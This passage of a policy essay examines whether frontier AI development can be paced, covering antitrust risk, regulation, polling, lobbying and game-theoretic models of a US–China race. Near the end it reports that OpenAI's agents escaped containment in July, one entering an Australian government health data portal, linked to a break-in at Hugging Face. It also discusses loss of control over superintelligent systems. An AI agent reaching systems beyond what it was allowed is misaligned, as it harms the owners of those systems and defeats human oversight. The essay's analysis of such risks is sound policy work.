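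Accenture, a consulting company, has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. A large consulting firm could meet those criteria and still want to keep a valuable client.

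Critics also question METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that period.

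Independent evaluators may still be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably check a simple commitment, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but they would need far more help to certify that a company is doing nothing dangerous anywhere.

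### Why the law distrusts such pacts

Competition normally forces companies to offer better products or lower prices. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, customers would pay more for each loaf and the bakers could earn more for less work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, therefore prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly resembles the bakers' agreement because customers would wait longer for better products.

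Courts judge such agreements in two ways. Some kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output with no other purpose, are illegal *per se*, so the plaintiff need not show that the agreement did harm, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They look at what the agreement restricts, why the companies made it and how it affects competition, then weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

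Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason often decides the case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court treats as a plain restriction of output. Even under the rule of reason, courts mainly consider benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous.

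Joint testing is legally safer than an agreement to slow down. Companies that share the cost of developing a test, or tell each other about a newly discovered way to misuse a model, can make better products and still compete on when to release them. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second looks very different to a court. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects joint research, though only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

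A company can also slow down on its own, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic's six-week delay raises no Section 1 problem if nobody else agreed to it. In a stag hunt, a company can build trust by promising to slow down if its rivals do, but a court could read that promise as an offer and a rival's public promise to do the same as an acceptance.

### The lawsuit and the exemption

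Four consumers made that argument in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a class action they filed in a federal court in California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

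The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite no leaked messages or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They use Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. According to Stan, they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

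The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies agreed on something, not just that they held similar views. The public replies were vague, and Musk's contained no plan. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that customers lost anything, since OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models that autumn. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers may advise against talks that could produce evidence for another lawsuit.

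In his essay, Amodei suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions for certain forms of coordination. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by large companies to protect themselves from competitors.

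Hanley and Rao (2026) also oppose an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Their case is strong for shared tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators, because none of these requires rivals to agree on how fast to go. It is weaker for a joint limit on training or AI research, which pacing would eventually require. For that, the companies need either an exemption or a law that imposes the limit, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

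### The cartel objection

A pact to slow down could be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose, in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 10% a year, while its rival's lowers that profit by 12%. Each firm's profit then shrinks by about 2% a year if both race, but by only about 1% if both go at half speed. Both would gain from slowing down because most of their effort goes into taking customers from each other. Real AI companies also spend enormous sums training models that soon become outdated, so they would save a great deal by replacing them less often.

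The leading companies would also gain the most from preserving the current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for the race to slow down. The American Conservative adds that heavy safety rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over newcomers. Strict rules could also hold back open-source models, which anyone can download and which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the leading companies help choose the tests and evaluators, they can set standards that suit themselves.

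An executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still prefer the safety rule that hurts competitors most, and may not realize it. If companies agreed on such a rule, customers would pay more and wait longer for useful products, including new medicines, while the companies took credit for their restraint.

The best reply is that a product can harm people who don't buy it. The bakers' pact harms the town because people want the bread and the bread endangers nobody. If each loaf carried a small risk of burning the town down, bakers competing freely would bake too much, and the town would be better off with somewhat less bread. The argument for pacing is the same, and it depends on how large the danger is. Even if some reduction is justified, the bakers might not choose the right amount, because they would consider their profits as well as the risk of fire.

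A limit on the most capable models also differs from an ordinary cartel because it holds back the leaders first. Newcomers can keep improving their models until they reach the same limit. Altman and Brockman say they want a market in which many companies can succeed, with standards that allow different technical approaches, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Newcomers could still suffer if the standards required expensive audits of models far from the frontier.

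The objection is therefore strongest against a private pact in which the leading companies set the limit, decide when to raise it, and choose the evaluators. It is much weaker against a public limit that covers only dangerous capabilities, leaves companies free to compete on price, and ends if the danger turns out to be small. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei also prefers a law to a private agreement. But established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens their rivals, so his preference doesn't settle what his motive is.

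## Will voters and governments require restraint?

A law can slow every developer at once, without the antitrust problems of an agreement between companies. Legislators will pass one only if voters demand it strongly enough, or if enough of the industry stops resisting.

### Why a company might want regulation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish companies each end up with a payoff of 2, while a law that makes both careful gives each a payoff of 3. An executive can therefore cut safety this year and sincerely ask for a law against doing so, because the law would remove the disadvantage of being careful when a competitor is not.

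Calls for regulation can therefore be partly self-interested, as Bueno de Mesquita notes in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But some companies would lose from a common rule. A company that is behind may be counting on lighter precautions to catch up, and one that thinks the danger is slight would expect to give up revenue for no benefit.

Breaking a rule also has to cost more than obeying it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted in June. The bill would fine large frontier developers up to $1 million per violation per day. If a law with such fines required a month's delay, a developer that ignored it would owe about $30 million for one violation. Based on Anthropic's third-quarter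 figures, the delay would cost roughly $230 million to $770 million in lost growth, so a purely selfish company would pay the fine. The draft mainly requires published safety plans and an audit every six months, which would cost much less than a delay, so the fine may be large enough for those.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule can also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The developer invests first, the specialist builds on its work and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Before either invests, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

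A simple version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 1 of revenue, which two companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the added revenue, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist does exactly what the law requires, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

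| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Finished product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer's model at least 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Developer's model at least 0.5, finished product at least 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

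In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without a rule. Each would have liked to invest more if it could be sure that the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that it requires no more safety than the market would have produced without it. A weak rule can backfire when it covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers only the developer. They prove that some backfiring rule exists whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out racing. It still suggests that laws could backfire if they regulate only the uses of AI and require little more than hospitals or banks already demand.

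Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want the law to focus on large developers, but for a different reason. They argue that a system's danger increasingly depends on the software and computing power around the model, so a legal definition based on the model alone soon becomes outdated. They would regulate the company as a whole, as American law does with banks and insurers.

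### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast and the government should do more about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans want more regulation. Voters chose caution by about four to one in both Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports similar results from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

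| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should rules put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
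| Annenberg | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence"? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8, 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing "too fast," "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

People's answers depend on the options they are given. When Fox News made voters choose between being careful and beating China, they chose being careful. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, reports that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow down. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under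 two thirds supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven", which sounds milder than stopping but could last just as long.

Many people who want regulation also doubt that the government can do it well. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. Most voters say they want AI regulation, but a politician who opposes it may therefore lose few votes to an opponent they trust no more.

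### What voters acted on

Most people voted on issues other than AI in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (Bolt, 2026) gives exit-poll figures of 90% for corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war, 73% for immigration and 56% for AI and data centres. Even the 56% overstates concern about dangerous AI, because it includes people who were thinking of nearby power stations.

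Voters have acted against data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, including most self-identified Republicans.

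Annenberg's figures suggest this movement was more about the buildings than about AI. Between its spring and summer surveys, the share of people opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise (42% and 39%), and the share who wanted more regulation barely moved (65% and 68%). Unlike the danger from a frontier model, a data centre's drawbacks are local, neighbours can expect them soon, and a local ballot lets those neighbours decide directly whether to accept them.

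The ballots may still slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. But a developer can build in the next county, and a shortage of computing power does not lead a developer to use a larger share of it for safety.

### What governments have compelled so far

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order requires nothing of developers. Amodei wanted it to require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

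On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. No other American measure has so directly changed what developers released. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to disclose information about the framework. If a developer cannot see what the government demands of its rivals, the framework gives it little assurance that they are being careful.

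California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but doesn't take effect until January 2027. Neither law requires a company to delay a dangerous model. SB 53 has changed companies' documents but may not have changed their behavior. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document to the state and work from another.

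The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, which is more than the company would lose from a month's delay. The Commission has reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. It has not fined either company, and some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers internal testing, where the summer's break-ins began.

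California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, careless testing could become expensive for every developer. OpenAI had introduced its new monitoring months earlier, so the suit cannot be the reason for it.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It has not passed, and no developer is known to have changed its plans because of it.

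### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. It would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which sets them out in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a model's alignment, monitoring and security before it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It also reports serious incidents.
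2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. Regulators may block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outsiders with employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
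5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds, and no company may train or deploy a model beyond one unless its safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no values.

He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

The fourth element, a waiting period, is the most specific. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each new model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait limits how often a new generation can arrive but not how much it improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI made roughly this complaint to TechCrunch, saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where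 it is today".

The second and fifth elements depend on regulators being able to recognise a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet do this reliably, so a company might carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but does not see how to write a requirement that would stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed its own research threshold, which lends some support to both objections. They apply less to a fixed wait, although someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable".

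### Lobbying and campaign money

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's lobbyists had shown Congress a much weaker bill. Politico revealed it on October 16, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe its terms.

| | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk |
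| Who blocks it | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators, through a set procedure |
| State laws | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |
| Wait before a model helps build its successors | None | 60 to 90 days |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from Obernolte and Trahan. By the end of November he was harsher, noting that it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and saying the company's lobbying fitted that of a company that wanted to race with as little oversight as possible. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, had told earlier critics that the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into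 legal language. Mowshowitz rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because he takes the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a compromise he finds unacceptable.

If Anthropic wants a common rule for the reason Bueno de Mesquita gives, it should prefer one strict enough to hold back its rivals. The October draft would have done little to hold them back. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

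Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote policies that favour data centres. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political network whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state rules and supports candidates who want a light national standard. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence, so at OpenAI too, the company's essays and its leaders' political spending can support different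 policies.

### The case against required restraint

Delay postpones benefits as well as dangers. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Doctors could still use a finished model during a 90-day wait, which bars only work on its successors, but those successors would arrive later. Suppose AI's benefits would be worth the same amount every year for 50 years. A three-month delay would give up 0.5% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing them all by more than half a percentage point. Many people who fear a catastrophe would accept that trade. But patients who die during the delay would miss any benefit from the later models, and nobody has measured how much risk a wait would remove.

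In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that hurt start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says that only companies with many lawyers can afford to comply with such rules, so established companies will write them and keep new competitors out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators would come from a movement closely tied to Anthropic's founders.

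The main proposals do exempt small firms. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework applies only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up like Argil would be well below both thresholds. The objection is stronger for a company just above them. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Requirements that grow with a company's size would reduce this disadvantage, and public funding for evaluators would reduce the industry's influence over them.

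Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Recent events support this worry. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced its best models off the market in June, and outsiders still cannot see the rules the administration applies. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock's point that emergency shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to turn against a company he dislikes. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft does, would protect against this but could leave a dangerous model running while the court decides. A reasonable compromise would be a short emergency order that lapses unless a court confirms it.

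Finally, American rules could help foreign rivals. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a sixth to a half of that, and each major model would bring a new wait. He would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. American developers could probably stay ahead through the first wait or two, but they would struggle to do so through a long series if Chinese developers never slowed down.

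### What could pass

Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and they have largely resisted overriding state safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says Democratic control improves the chances of a law but notes that Trump can veto one. He has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so supporters would need many Republican votes. Most Republican voters say the government has done too little about AI, but their representatives face little risk of losing votes over it while those voters care more about prices.

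## Will rival states hold back?

A federal law would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Trump long insisted that regulation would help China take the lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and many people who fear AI more than he does share this worry. Their argument against a national slowdown has four premises:

1. China is close enough behind to overtake the United States.
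2. China would not slow down, whatever the United States did.
3. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage.
4. That state could control what it had built.

The argument depends on all four claims. If China is far behind or would slow down too, the United States can wait without falling behind. If winning brings no lasting advantage, or the winner loses control of its system, the race is not worth winning.

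### How close is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the recent gap at six and a half months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government estimate that China's best downloadable models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may since have started to widen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that American export controls and measures against copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

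The gap also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, immediately topped a coding leaderboard. British and American government institutes then tested how far it could exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%. The US could still be several months ahead, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

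Americans with very different estimates of their country's lead in AI have argued against slowing down. David Sacks argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, every month counts. Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year and gave this as a reason not to share technology or slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable and getting no clear answer from anyone.

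China's speed also depends partly on American technology. Chinese developers use American chips, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) can help them follow the leaders cheaply. Suppose the United States leads by six months and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after a year. If half of China's speed comes from following American models, China slows to three quarters of full speed and takes two years to catch up.

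### Would China slow down?

Chinese leaders talk about controlling AI more readily than Trump does. Xi Jinping said in the summer that AI should always remain under human control, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Western researchers in proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) call the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States promising.

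Official concern in China is not an offer to slow down. Nor has it made every Chinese developer careful, since Kimi K3 helped testers with cyberattacks despite its safeguards. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). A Chinese official who believed this might treat an American proposal to slow down as a trick.

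El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) concludes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems willing to slow down AI development. But this does not show that China would refuse a joint slowdown, because the United States has not offered one. Chinese officials can also cite Trump's public refusal to slow down as a reason against restraint, just as Americans cite China.

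### What would the winner get?

American developers have led since 2023 without shutting out their rivals. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all use Chinese models, El Financiero reports. But past leads are a poor guide if AI begins rapidly improving itself. If AI research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Even then, a rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate unless the leader's AI could disable those weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage.

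The premise that the winner could control its system has the least support. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July, and one of them also entered an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A superintelligent system would be much harder to contain. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he could hardly imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

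These two premises are also in tension, because a more powerful system would give its owner a greater advantage but would be harder to control.

### Two readings of the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. A state that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance might go to war to prevent it, and the winner of the race might lose control of its own system. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) also places the danger in the contest itself, comparing it to a fight over a steering wheel. On this reading, each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so, as in the stag hunt.

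Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by racing even if its rival holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by one country would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

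Whether rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game can depend on how bad they think a loss of control would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reports that a RAND analysis by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

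Roussel and colleagues calculate where that change happens. In their model, two states each choose once between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, with no such chance. Four variables determine the better choice:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** what a state loses if its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
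- **Cost of losing control (*C*):** how bad a catastrophe is for both states, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how far luck, instead of capability and speed, decides who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1, the factor is about 4.5, so a state that races against an equal but pausing rival wins 82% of the time. With *W* = 1, the formulas give these payoffs to a state facing an equal:

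| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 4, each state does best by making the same choice as its rival, which is a trust dilemma. At a cost of 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races, because the pausing state may still win and would then avoid the catastrophe.

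The boundaries between these cases move with the other variables:

| Equal states | A joint pause is stable from a cost of | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize and more uncertainty both favour a pause. A government that took the risk of human extinction seriously could easily put the harm above 8.9, but one that imagined only an expensive accident would not.

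If one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, and the rival races even if the leader pauses. The leader then still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A clear American lead could therefore make it worthwhile for the United States to pause, even though China would still race.

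The model understates how hard a moratorium would be. In it, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe, whereas a real pause might end with the safety problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but much of their evidence is opinion polls, safety institutes and declarations from 2023 and 2024. Trump's refusal to slow down is evidence against their claim.

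### The suicide region

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a model in which a catastrophe again hurts both states equally. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the system works and brings a prize *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise, both states suffer a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- **First to deploy:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
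- **Other state:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares them. Suppose the prize is 60, the cost is 10, the chance of success is one half and the winner takes everything:

| Loss in a catastrophe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from letting the rival deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 |

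Deploying first is better by 20 in both rows, although both states would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states race like this the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20 to 120 if the loss is 100, and from 20 to 220 if the loss is 200. A larger loss therefore makes more races irrational for the participants but doesn't stop any of them.

The key assumption is that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. Tan models a race already under way and assumes the rival will accelerate regardless, so waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe. In the moratorium model, by contrast, a state reduces the danger by pausing, and a joint pause is possible.

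A small change to Tan's example brings the two models closer together. If the rival might also wait, and both states get 0 if neither deploys, a state facing a loss of 100 should wait unless it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to deploy. With a loss of 200, the threshold rises to 80%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again when the rival's choice is in doubt. Tan's result describes what happens after states have lost trust in each other, and does not show that they could never have built that trust.

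Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter states. The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits this prediction, since it led companies to pause some training but did not lead either government to slow AI down.

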